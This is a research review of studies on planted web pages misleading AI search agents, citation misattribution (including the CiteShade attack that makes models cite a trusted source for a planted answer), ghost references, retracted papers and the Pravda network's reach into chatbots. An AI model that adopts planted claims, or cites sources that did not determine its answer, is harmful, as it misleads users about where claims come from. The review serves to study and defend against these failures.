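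| Study | Task | Where the false text appears | What counts as failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Research reports | One document that any search could return | Report endorses the false conclusion | 54.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Consumer and advice reports | One altered page, if searches return it | Report names the invented product | 22–37% |
| Dong and colleagues | Questions with a safety risk | One website, first search only | Answer contains the intended harm | 4.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 77.8% (GPT-4.1-mini), up to three searches |
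| Bi and colleagues | Shopping advice | 770 pages among 72,039 | Answer recommends an invented brand the agent saw | 27–69%, no warning |
| Luo and colleagues | Product comparison | Three pages among the ordinary ones | Target product is the top pick | 0–6% |

The difference in competing evidence probably explains most of the conflict. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary pages all drew on a table of scores that contradicted the planted claim, and the agents always picked the right product when nothing was planted. In Zhu and colleagues' chemistry example, there is unlikely to be a page stating that a particular software setting does not exist. An agent that cross-checks finds nothing else about the setting, much as it would in a data void, and can easily overlook that absence.

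A second condition in Luo and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They again planted three pages, but these reported that the target product led on an invented performance measure that the ordinary pages never mentioned. The agents were the same as before, but now nothing directly contradicted the planted claim. At least 96% of reports included the invented measure, and the target became the top pick in 16% of runs with 18 ordinary pages and 28% of runs with six.

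The studies also define failure differently. Luo and colleagues count only a first-place recommendation, while Zhang and colleagues count any mention. Luo and colleagues' agents ranked the target product somewhere in every report, so under Zhang and colleagues' definition their failure rate would be 100%, with or without an attack.

When and how often the false text appears also matters. *SafeSearch* found fewer failures when agents had to search more, and Zhu and colleagues found less adoption when the documents appeared early. Both results are direct evidence of dilution, but it is far from complete, since 40.5% of reports still adopted a false conclusion whose documents had appeared in the first search. An attacker whose pages appear in every search avoids much of this dilution. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) assumes that every search on the target topic returns at least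 one planted page. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, the altered page failed to appear in a quarter to two-fifths of runs.

Some models resist planted pages much better than others. On the same test cases, one page succeeded 4.6% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 77.8% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini, so testing only one of these models could support either the claim that one page seldom suffices or the claim that it usually does. Newer models are not reliably better. HAE-GEO's agents ran on models from late 2025 and 2026, and most of them recommended invented brands in more than a third of the runs where they saw one.

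One false page can therefore be enough, as it was in more than half of Zhu and colleagues' reports, but this is much less likely when good pages contradict it. A direct test would keep the agent and the false page the same and vary only the number of pages that contradict it. Luo and colleagues came closest when they cut the ordinary pages from 18 to six, but they planted three pages instead of one. Even with six ordinary pages, the false claim prevailed only 6% of the time.

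## Experiments on citations that name the wrong source

When an agent repeats a planted claim but cites a different source, nothing in the answer leads readers to the planted document, which they could have opened and judged if the agent had cited it.

### How a model chooses a citation

In many systems, the model generates the citation marker as text, like the rest of the answer. OpenAI's *citation formatting* guide, for example, recommends that the model write a source identifier, which the developer's software then turns into a link. Anthropic guarantees that the citations its feature returns are valid pointers, but a valid pointer may lead to a document other than the one that determined the answer.

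van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked at this process inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how the model's tendency to start a citation changed. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the answer word was not among the strongest influences. When they amplified the components involved in citing, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously missed, and its answers hardly changed. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate processes, at least for one-fact questions in this model.

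In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer questions from five passages. They then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited, left the supporting passage in place and asked again. The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The four words were the only change to the model's input, so they caused all of these moves.

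These figures measure how often a few matching words can redirect a citation. The share of ordinary citations that name the wrong source could be higher or lower. Wallat and colleagues reported rates of up to 57% from an earlier version of the test on a much larger model, but those rates aren't comparable with these because they had no similar control and counted only answers in which the copied words reappeared.

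Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. The experiment could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not one of seven or more.

Asking a model which passages it used is also unreliable. In *OmniTrace*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid passages from a model and measured how much less probable its original response became. Hiding the passages the model named had about half the effect of hiding those with the highest internal attention weights. But for individual sentences, the two methods performed about equally well, so the model's own account had some value.

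### Position and labels

Models also cite sources in some positions in the list more often than others. *CiteShade*, a September 2026 paper by Fuzheng Guo of City University of Hong Kong, gave a small model three sources per question. With no attack, the model cited the first source in 6% of its answers, the second in 25% and the third in 20%.

The sources in those positions had different contents, which could explain some of the difference. Guo therefore changed the order, and the share of answers citing one source rose from 0% to 40%. In another run he swapped the labels and left the texts in place. The model then cited the original label in 20% of answers and the text that had carried that label in 10%. All of these rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests a very small sample.

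Two larger studies disagree about how much position matters. *What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of nearly identical product reviews. In this study, the order almost completely determined which review a model cited first, and the models favored the one placed first.

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied real searches by an agent running on GPT-5.4. The agent cited 85.1% of the documents that first appeared at the top of a list of search results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place. Search engines are designed to put the best pages first, so to separate position from quality, Selvam and Ghosh replayed the searches after swapping two documents that supported the same fact. The higher position raised a document's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points in the main experiment and by 0.0 points in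 a second set of 56 pairs.

The models in the first study usually cited only one of two interchangeable pages, so the choice had to depend on something arbitrary. The GPT-5.4 agent typically attached 29 citations to six documents and could easily cite both. Position probably matters much less when a model can cite several sources and they differ in quality.

Authorship labels can affect which passages a model cites, even when the text stays the same. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, labelled passages as written by either a human or a language model. When the passage with the answer had the "human" label and the other passages had the "language model" label, 66.1% of GPT-4's citations were to the right passage. When they swapped the labels, the figure fell to 60.3%. For Llama 3, it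 fell from 59.9% to 44.8%.

### An attack on the citation as well as the answer

CiteShade tests whether an attacker can exploit these habits. Each question came with three sources, two of which were genuine evidence for the correct answer. Guo replaced the third with a document that supported a particular wrong answer. The attack succeeded fully if the model gave that wrong answer and cited a chosen trusted source that didn't support it. He tested six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 100 questions from each of two datasets. The models have roughly two to eight billion parameters.

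The main attack made the reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, give the attacker's chosen wrong answer 68% of the time, up from 1%. Before the attack, the model matched the correct answer on only 46 of the 100 questions.

Misattribution was much less common, occurring in 13 of 100 cases (margin of error about 8% to 21%). The model often adopted the false answer but cited a different source or none.

The models varied widely. The table shows the main attack, with the last column from the second dataset and the others from the first.

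| Model | Cites the trusted source, no attack | Gives the planted answer | Misattribution | Misattribution, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.41 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.49 |

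Guo concludes that the models most willing to cite are the most vulnerable. Qwen2-VL-2B fits this trivially, because it almost never cites and so has little chance to cite the wrong source. The other five models show no such pattern. Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source often in ordinary use and had the lowest misattribution rate of the five on both datasets, while Gemma-4-E4B cited it less often and had the highest. Gemma-4-E4B also follows instructions most readily, and its misattribution rate reached 0.84 when the planted document contained explicit instructions.

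### Measuring which source determined the answer

Guo removed each source in turn to find out which one an answer depended on. A source's influence is the difference between the model's probabilities for the words of the answer with and without the source, added up over the whole answer. Guo measured this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the probabilities don't change, and excluded citation markers.

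The causal citation gap is the largest influence of any source minus the influence of the cited source:

gap = max(Δ₁, Δ₂, Δ₃) − Δ(cited)

Suppose the three sources have influences of 4.2, 0.1 and 0.0, and the answer cites the second. The gap is 4.2 − 0.1 = 4.1, which means nearly all the influence came from a source the answer didn't cite. If the answer had cited the first source, the gap would be zero.

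A zero gap does not prove that a citation is faithful. If the model answered entirely from memory, all three influences would be about zero, and so would the gap, whichever source it cited. The gap can help detect when the model cited one source but relied on another, but not when it relied on no source at all.

### The causal claim in the abstract

According to the paper's abstract, deletion confirmed the malicious source as the causal driver "in every measured case". Those cases were 20 wrong answers from each of five simpler attacks, whether or not the answers cited the trusted source. The test did not include the main attack.

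Guo's separate analysis of the main attack gives a much weaker result. The planted document had the largest influence in only five of the 13 misattributed answers (38%), though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from about 18% to 64%. In seven others, the cited source had the largest influence. If misattribution counts only when the planted document was the main influence, the rate drops from 0.13 to 0.05.

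The two tests also measured different things. The first measured how much less likely the wrong answer became without a given source, and the second measured how much the whole response changed. A trusted source can supply most of a response's wording while the planted document supplies the one false name in it. The figure of five in 13 may therefore understate how often the planted document caused the error.

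The planted documents almost certainly caused most of the wrong answers, because the model almost never gave those answers without them. It gave the wrong answers just as rarely when Guo only scrambled the words of the third source. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that the cited source had no real influence. All 13 answers are still misattributions, because the cited source didn't support the wrong answer, however much it influenced the rest of the response.

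### Two checks

Guo first tried a support check run by another language model. It rejected 11 of the 13 misattributed answers from the main attack, but it also rejected 29 of the 49 answers with citations that the model gave without an attack, a false-positive rate of 0.59. Many of the mistakes involved sentences that only identified the source of information, so the checker had no factual claim to judge.

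The true false-positive rate may be lower. Guo treats all 49 citations as legitimate because nobody had attacked the system, but the model was often wrong even without an attack, so some of the rejected citations were probably wrong. The result also comes from only one checker and one weak model, and other checking tools may do better.

His alternative, deletion-based verification, reruns the question without each source in turn and calculates the causal citation gap. If the gap is too large, the software flags the answer, removes the most influential source and generates a new answer. With three sources, the check takes four runs of the model. Against the main attack on the reference model, it caught six of the 13 misattributed answers and wrongly flagged 15% of the other answers with citations. The misattribution rate fell from 0.13 to 0.07.

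An attacker who anticipated the check could offset most of that gain. Under this attack, misattribution rose to 0.21 without the check and was still 0.12 with it, about the same as under the main attack without the check.

The check works worst on some of the models that misattribute most often. On the first dataset, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini had more than twice the reference model's misattribution rate. Even without an attack, their citations often named a source other than the most influential one, so a large gap was normal for them. A threshold high enough to allow for this gap caught no misattribution, while a threshold of zero produced a false-positive rate between 28% and 45%.

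Repeated claims cause another problem, because an answer can depend on a fact without needing any single passage that states it. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long documents that stated the same fact in more than one place. They hid the passage that the benchmark listed as the evidence, and then hid every copy they had found. Across four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the listed passage was hidden, but not when all the known copies were. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 answers per model.

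In citation laundering, the same claim normally appears in several sources. If the official's assistant had retrieved the blog post, the review article and the product page about quiet tuning, removing any one would have left the claim in the other two, so each page might seem to have little influence. Removing all three together would show that the answer depended on the claim, but, as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model used.

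Random variation also makes deletion tests harder to interpret. Guo set his models to choose the most probable word every time, whereas deployed systems often include some randomness. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from identical inputs, whether a particular document was cited changed 15% of the time. A citation that disappears after a source is removed might have disappeared anyway, so a reliable test would need several runs with the source and several without it.

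### Larger models and longer reports

CiteShade didn't test any of the leading commercial models, and its rates are a poor guide to them. Larger models recall more facts, so they may be better at rejecting a false answer to a question about a film or an actor. That advantage would be smaller for questions about a new technique like quiet tuning, which might not be in their training text. GPT-5.4's citations also showed almost no position effect, which suggests that one of the tendencies behind the attack may be weaker in larger models, or in longer answers.

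*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared systems that answer scientific questions. GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers but scored 0.417 for how well the cited text supported them, compared with 0.758 for a system designed to correct citations. The paper attributes the low score to GPT-5.5 answering mostly from memory. The score doesn't measure whether the sources influenced the answers, so careless citing could also have produced it. If the paper's explanation is right, a deletion test would find little influence from any source and might pass the citations.

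Longer reports create more opportunities for error than a short question with three sources, especially when several agents pass notes to an orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced unsupported or badly cited sentences back through three open-source systems, with no attacker involved. Agents that summarised one document at a time made relatively few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose at the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its notes didn't support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping a citation or relying on a note that had none. These percentages are approximate because a language model classified the errors, and it matched human judgements on 76% of 50 sample sentences.

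Hirsch and colleagues' method compares each agent's output with its input, which locates the step where a citation went wrong but doesn't measure how much each source influenced the answer. To find out how often a leading deep-research product attributes a planted claim to a trusted source, researchers would need to plant a document containing the claim, let the product write a full report, and repeat the run without the document.

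## Audits of the sources AI systems use

In an audit, researchers ask questions of a system that the public already uses and examine the sources in its answers, or they search the text that developers train models on, without planting any material themselves. They can measure how often weak sources turn up for a given set of questions. They can seldom show that a source caused an answer, because they usually can't rerun the question with that source removed.

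### How credible are the cited websites?

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) tested Perplexity, Qwen Chat and two versions of ChatGPT with web search on. They used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local issues. They put each claim to each assistant six times, three times as a user who wanted to check it and three times as one who believed it. To rate the cited websites, they relied mainly on Media Bias/Fact Check, a database that covers about 8,000 sites.

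| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Non-credible, user doubts the claim | Non-credible, user believes it | Conversations with a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 75.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 2.7% | 14% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 71.4% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 15% |

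Only about 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited an average of 20 sources per conversation, so 15% of its conversations included at least one disinformation site. GPT-4o's worst result was on the war in Ukraine, where 4.6% of its sources were non-credible.

Users who believed a claim got slightly worse sources from the two OpenAI models. Vykopal and colleagues take this to suggest that a question's wording affects what the assistant retrieves. That is plausible, but even GPT-4o's increase, from 1.8% to 2.7%, is within the margin of error.

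When GPT-5 switched to its slower "thinking" mode, 85.8% of the sources it cited were credible, compared with 69.8% otherwise. It switched modes automatically, in 58 of 600 conversations, so better sources may simply have been available for those questions.

These rates probably make the assistants look better than they are. Fact-checkers had already written about every claim, and about 89% of the ChatGPT conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. The rates also exclude unrated websites, so a page like Germain's hot dog ranking would not have counted.

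The audit checked whether the cited pages supported the factual statements in the answers. The share supported ranged from 74% for Qwen Chat to 86% for Perplexity. Qwen Chat rarely cited non-credible sites, but when it did, those sites supported around 60% of the factual statements in the answer.

In a much larger audit, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The websites it cited were more credible on average than those on the first page of ordinary results, and nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on that page.

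An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found the opposite, that AI Overviews cite less credible sources than ordinary search does. Xu and colleagues point out that Aral's group sorted websites into broad categories, while their own study used a numerical score that separates good and mediocre sites within a category. The two groups also used different searches at different times, so the scoring method may not fully explain the difference in their findings.

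Xu and colleagues then split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 4% conflicted with those pages, and for another 7%, the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the claim. Whether a claim had support was largely unrelated to how credible its sources were. Restricting a system to reputable websites would therefore not stop it from misreporting them.

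Agreement between AI systems may also be weak evidence, because they can draw on the same few websites. *Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) audited ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews on mental health questions and found that ten websites supplied 43.6% of the English-language citations. Asking for sources changed the mix only modestly.

### AI-written pages as sources

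Some of the pages that AI systems cite are AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real users' questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The detection program Pangram classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated, though any detector makes some mistakes. AI-generated text can be accurate, but an AI-generated page that only restates earlier pages adds a step between the reader and the original source.

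Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found 1,050 citations in it to conversations that people had held with Grok and shared on X. A user can therefore prompt Grok to make a statement and publish the conversation, and Grokipedia may then cite it. The paper calls this "LLM auto-citogenesis". The count doesn't show how many of the cited statements were false.

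### Retracted papers

Thelwall and four co-authors reported in 2025 that ChatGPT had assessed 217 retracted or otherwise questionable articles 30 times each, and that none of the 6,510 assessments mentioned the problem. ChatGPT may have had no information about the retractions, or it may have had the information and left it out.

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models, running without web access, the titles and abstracts of 161 articles from the same collection and asked whether each had been retracted. Journals had retracted all 161 before October 2023, early enough for the models to have learned about the retractions in training. GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered no for 82% of the articles, Gemma 3 27B for 84% and DeepSeek R1 for 88%.

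These should have been easy cases because Thelwall's group had picked the articles that got the most attention on social media. All three models did recognise the same 14 retractions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. But the detailed reasons they gave for retractions were usually wrong.

The models almost never reported retractions that hadn't happened. Thelwall also tested them on about 34,000 articles that he took to be unretracted, and with the full text they made this mistake in about 0.1% of their usable answers. The set accidentally included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED" at the start of their titles. The models identified them in eight of nine attempts, so they could use a retraction label when the input included one.

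Training data often doesn't mark retracted papers as retracted. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, looked for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models. He estimates that it contains 12,229 of them, or nearly one in three. In health and biology, the share was 48%. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

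Several of Gracia's quality checks failed, and he reports each failure.

- In the first check of his matching rule, only 25 of 30 matches were correct, which was below his standard. He kept the rule, checked 150 new matches, found 145 correct and reduced the total accordingly. This seems a reasonable repair. Even at the first check's error rate, more than 10,000 retracted papers would remain.
- He tried to count papers in peS2o that cited retracted work after its retraction. This failed because the collection has almost no reference lists.
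- He switched to the database OpenAlex and found that 53% of a sample of retracted papers had citations from works published at least a year after the retraction. An attempt to classify how those works used the retracted papers then failed its check too. In the 24 citations he could confirm, none mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the paper's results.

Claude, an AI model, made all the readings and judgements, and separate sessions of Claude checked them, so an error common to all the sessions could have gone unnoticed. Gracia also co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool.

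A retracted paper isn't necessarily wrong. Journals had retracted 27% of the matched papers for errors or unreliable results, but 11% for plagiarism and 10% for duplicate publication, neither of which makes a result false.

Finding a paper in a training collection does not prove that any model learned from it. Gracia tested for this kind of learning using errors in European Union laws that the EU later corrected. He expected a model trained on the uncorrected laws to prefer the erroneous wording more often than the model it was built from. The trained model preferred that wording in 53.0% of cases and the original model in 54.6%, so the test gave no sign that the trained model had learned the errors.

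Thelwall's 2026 results apply only to models that answer from memory. A system with web search can look up retractions, and they are easy to find. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's citation sample as retracted. Another of his experiments suggests that larger models would use such a mark. He showed five models the original and corrected versions of passages from EU laws and asked which applied. Without labels, they chose correctly 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage was dated and labeled as original or corrected, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time.

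That test was easy because the labels made the answer nearly obvious. An AI research assistant has to find the label first, and later papers that rely on the retracted result don't have one.

### References that models invent

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, measured how often models produce ghost references from memory. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of 24,518 responses, the model named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four databases.

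The rate of ghost references ranged from 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, to 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Claude's rate was low partly because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it answered, 21.3% of its references were ghosts. The five models released in 2026 had a combined rate of 35.3%. Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the authors right only about half the time.

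The 55.4% figure is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use, because the sample includes small and outdated models and the prompt pushed them to give a complete reference. In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a ghost reference, so real sources for those passages may have been hard to find. However, any real paper would have counted, even one that didn't support the passage.

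Topaz and four of the same co-authors had already checked 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers, published between January 2023 and February 2026, for ghost references. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports 4,046 ghost references in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one ghost reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

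The overall figure is about one reference in 24,000, far below 55.4%. Most authors presumably don't ask a model to recall references, and some check what it gives them. The audit will also have missed some fabricated references. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers left out references without PubMed identifiers, and they estimated how many of the flagged references were truly fabricated but not how many fabricated ones they had overlooked.

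The sharpest increase began in mid-2024, as AI writing tools were spreading. AI probably explains much of it, but the audit could not determine the cause and also mentions paper mills and deliberate misconduct.

A search can turn up a ghost reference once it is in print. Suppose a model invents a study showing that quiet tuning works, and a journal publishes a paper that describes the finding and lists the study in its references, with a title, authors and a journal. An assistant searching for evidence on quiet tuning may retrieve that description and repeat the finding, along with the reference. A loose support check may then accept the published reference list as proof that the study exists.

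Topaz and colleagues describe ghost references whose identifiers belong to real but unrelated papers, so software that tests only whether the identifier works will accept them. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. The University of Eastern Finland says some of the ghost references have appeared in systematic reviews.

So far there is little sign that models learn published ghost references in training and repeat them. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the 50 passages that had contained a ghost reference in print, the models rarely reproduced it and generally invented a different one. Neither study checked whether a published ghost reference appeared in the answers of an assistant with web search.

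### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources in dozens of languages. It had about 150 sites in early 2025. In April 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put the number at 370, of which 286 were active. The sites publish nothing original, so a story that appears on dozens of them can have a single origin.

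In March 2025 NewsGuard published Sadeghi and Blachez's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the network, known as Pravda. They put each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 responses, NewsGuard scored 34% as repeating the claim, 48% as debunking it and 18% as non-responses. Fifty-six responses (12%) linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

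NewsGuard concluded that the network was deliberately infiltrating chatbots, a tactic known as LLM grooming. It noted that hardly any people read the sites. One English-language site had about 955 visitors a month, while the whole network published an estimated 3.6 million articles a year. NewsGuard also quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

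Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that data voids explain the results better. On 22 April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, repeating them from two countries to get 416 responses. Only 5% of the responses supported a false claim. Pravda sites appeared in 34 responses (8%), almost all from Copilot, and four of those 34 used the site to support a false claim.

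All the Pravda citations came from narrow questions. Five questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14 citations, and five that Alyukov and colleagues had matched to obscure Pravda stories produced 20. Three questions about well-known, widely debunked claims produced none. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the network had succeeded in grooming the models, its sites should have turned up for all kinds of questions.

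They also criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The last criticism looks overstated, because under NewsGuard's published rules an answer that classifies the claim as misinformation counts as a debunk. But an answer that repeats the claim with a caveat counts as misinformation, which raises the rate. The criticism of the type of prompts used is stronger, since a third of the prompts were attempts to produce falsehoods. NewsGuard's Sadeghi later told DW that the other two kinds of prompt had also produced false answers.

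The two sides partly mean different things by influence. The pattern Alyukov and colleagues found is evidence against grooming through training data, though they tested only three well-known claims. It is much weaker evidence against influence through live search, where planted pages would succeed mainly on topics with few competing pages. Live search clearly played a part in NewsGuard's audit, because one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, which was too recent to be in training data when the report came out two weeks later.

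Both explanations can be right, because a data void explains why a chatbot retrieved a Pravda page and the network explains why the page existed. Alyukov and colleagues doubt that the network targets data voids, since it translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject. They concede that they can't rule it out, but someone reading the chatbot's answer gets the same false claim either way.

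The network's articles have also reached readers through Wikipedia, a more reputable source. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily cited Pravda sites, which could bring in material from sanctioned outlets such as RT.

### Why the rates differ so much

Later audits have produced a wide range of figures. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested false claims in the news generally. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested pro-China claims in two languages. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard to test recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian claims.

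| Audit | Chatbots | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 Pravda claims, each put in three ways | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions on Kremlin claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NewsGuard, August 2025 | 10 | False claims in the news | 35% repeated the claim |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | Over 28% repeated the claim |
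| Lin and Blachez, July 2026 | 11 | 10 pro-China claims | 24% repeated the claim in English, 33% in Mandarin |
| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 foreign claims, each put in two ways | About 25% failed to debunk the claim |

Each figure comes from a set of questions chosen because they were likely to draw false answers, so none of them measures how often an ordinary user gets one. Google objected to NPR's test on these grounds, calling the questions "rare". NewsGuard's rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, but this may partly reflect harder claims rather than worse chatbots.

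Comparisons within one audit are more informative than comparisons between audits, because the questions stay the same. NPR also checked what ordinary search engines returned for its questions. The chatbots left a false claim completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did so more often. An audit without this comparison could make chatbots look like a new danger when ordinary search was worse.

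NPR's test also revealed a misattribution that nobody had staged for an experiment. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France after medical treatment, Meta AI credited the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The false credit came from a video that impersonated *Le Point* and had been spread by pro-Russian websites. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

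Even a fair comparison may not show the cause. Lin and Blachez attribute the higher rate in Mandarin to the Mandarin-language media that chatbots draw on. That is plausible, but the models may also have learned different things from Mandarin text in training. NPR found that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in answers that failed to debunk a claim than in those that succeeded. Those sources may have caused the failures, or there may have been few reliable pages to find, which would make Claude more likely to cite state-aligned sources and also make the claim harder to debunk. Testing this would require asking the same questions again with the state-aligned pages removed from the search results.

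## Whether readers and software catch the problem

A bad citation does less harm if the reader checks it before relying on the answer. Academic researchers should be better at checking than most people. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 researchers (11 PhD students and five postdocs) use chatbots for research tasks they had already planned, such as finding papers or summarising one. Each participant worked for 30 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions. Participants learned only afterwards that the study was about checking.

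### When researchers check an answer

Seven things influenced whether researchers checked a chatbot's answer: the type of task, how important checking seemed, whether checking was worth the effort, how accurate the answer looked, how much they trusted the chatbot, whether the answer seemed relevant, and whether it fitted the chatbot's earlier answers.

Researchers often checked an answer because something in it clashed with what they already knew. One became suspicious of a summary because it didn't sound like the paper's authors. Researchers who were new to a topic had less to compare an answer with and often accepted it. This matters because people tend to use research assistants for topics they don't know well.

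Six researchers put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or similar work. That saves effort, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the check may never happen. One good result could also lead researchers to stop checking. A researcher who had received inaccurate quotations in the past looked one up, found it in the paper, and didn't check the next two.

The researchers checked citations by opening links, looking up references in Google Scholar, judging journals and authors by reputation, and searching a source for the claim. These methods can catch ghost references and misattribution. One researcher asked three times for sources on a new topic and got references in proper academic format, including one that appeared neither on the linked page nor in Google Scholar. But searching a source for a phrase failed when the chatbot had paraphrased it. One researcher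 also discarded a paper because the search tool Consensus had wrongly labelled it a systematic review.

Some researchers used a second chatbot to check the first. One said "we have some common answer" when Gemini's answer matched the one he already had. Such agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct if both chatbots used the same sources.

None of the strategies in the study involved tracing a source's own citations back to the original experiment. Someone who used these strategies to check the official's three citations on quiet tuning would probably dismiss the blog and the product page as unacademic, find the claim in the review article and stop checking.

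We can't tell from the study how often researchers check, because the sample is small and people who quickly decide not to check rarely say so aloud.

### Invalid references raise trust too

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 participants representative of US adults. They took answers that Google's AI Overviews gave to nine queries, such as how often adults need vaccines, and randomly varied the presentation. Some participants saw the answers without references, while others saw them with references, some valid and some invented, broken or otherwise invalid. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was.

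References increased participants' trust, with no detectable difference between valid and invalid ones. References also led participants to click more and spend longer on the results, but too few participants may have looked closely enough to notice the invalid ones.

The answers were worded the same with and without references, so the experiment shows that a bad reference can make an answer more credible, not that participants believed false answers. The effect was statistically significant for three of the nine queries, on inflation, police oversight and jobs replaced by AI, but not for those on vaccines or climate change. People may also say they trust an answer without acting on it. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) also finds that citations raise trust, but notes that greater trust does not always make people rely on AI more.

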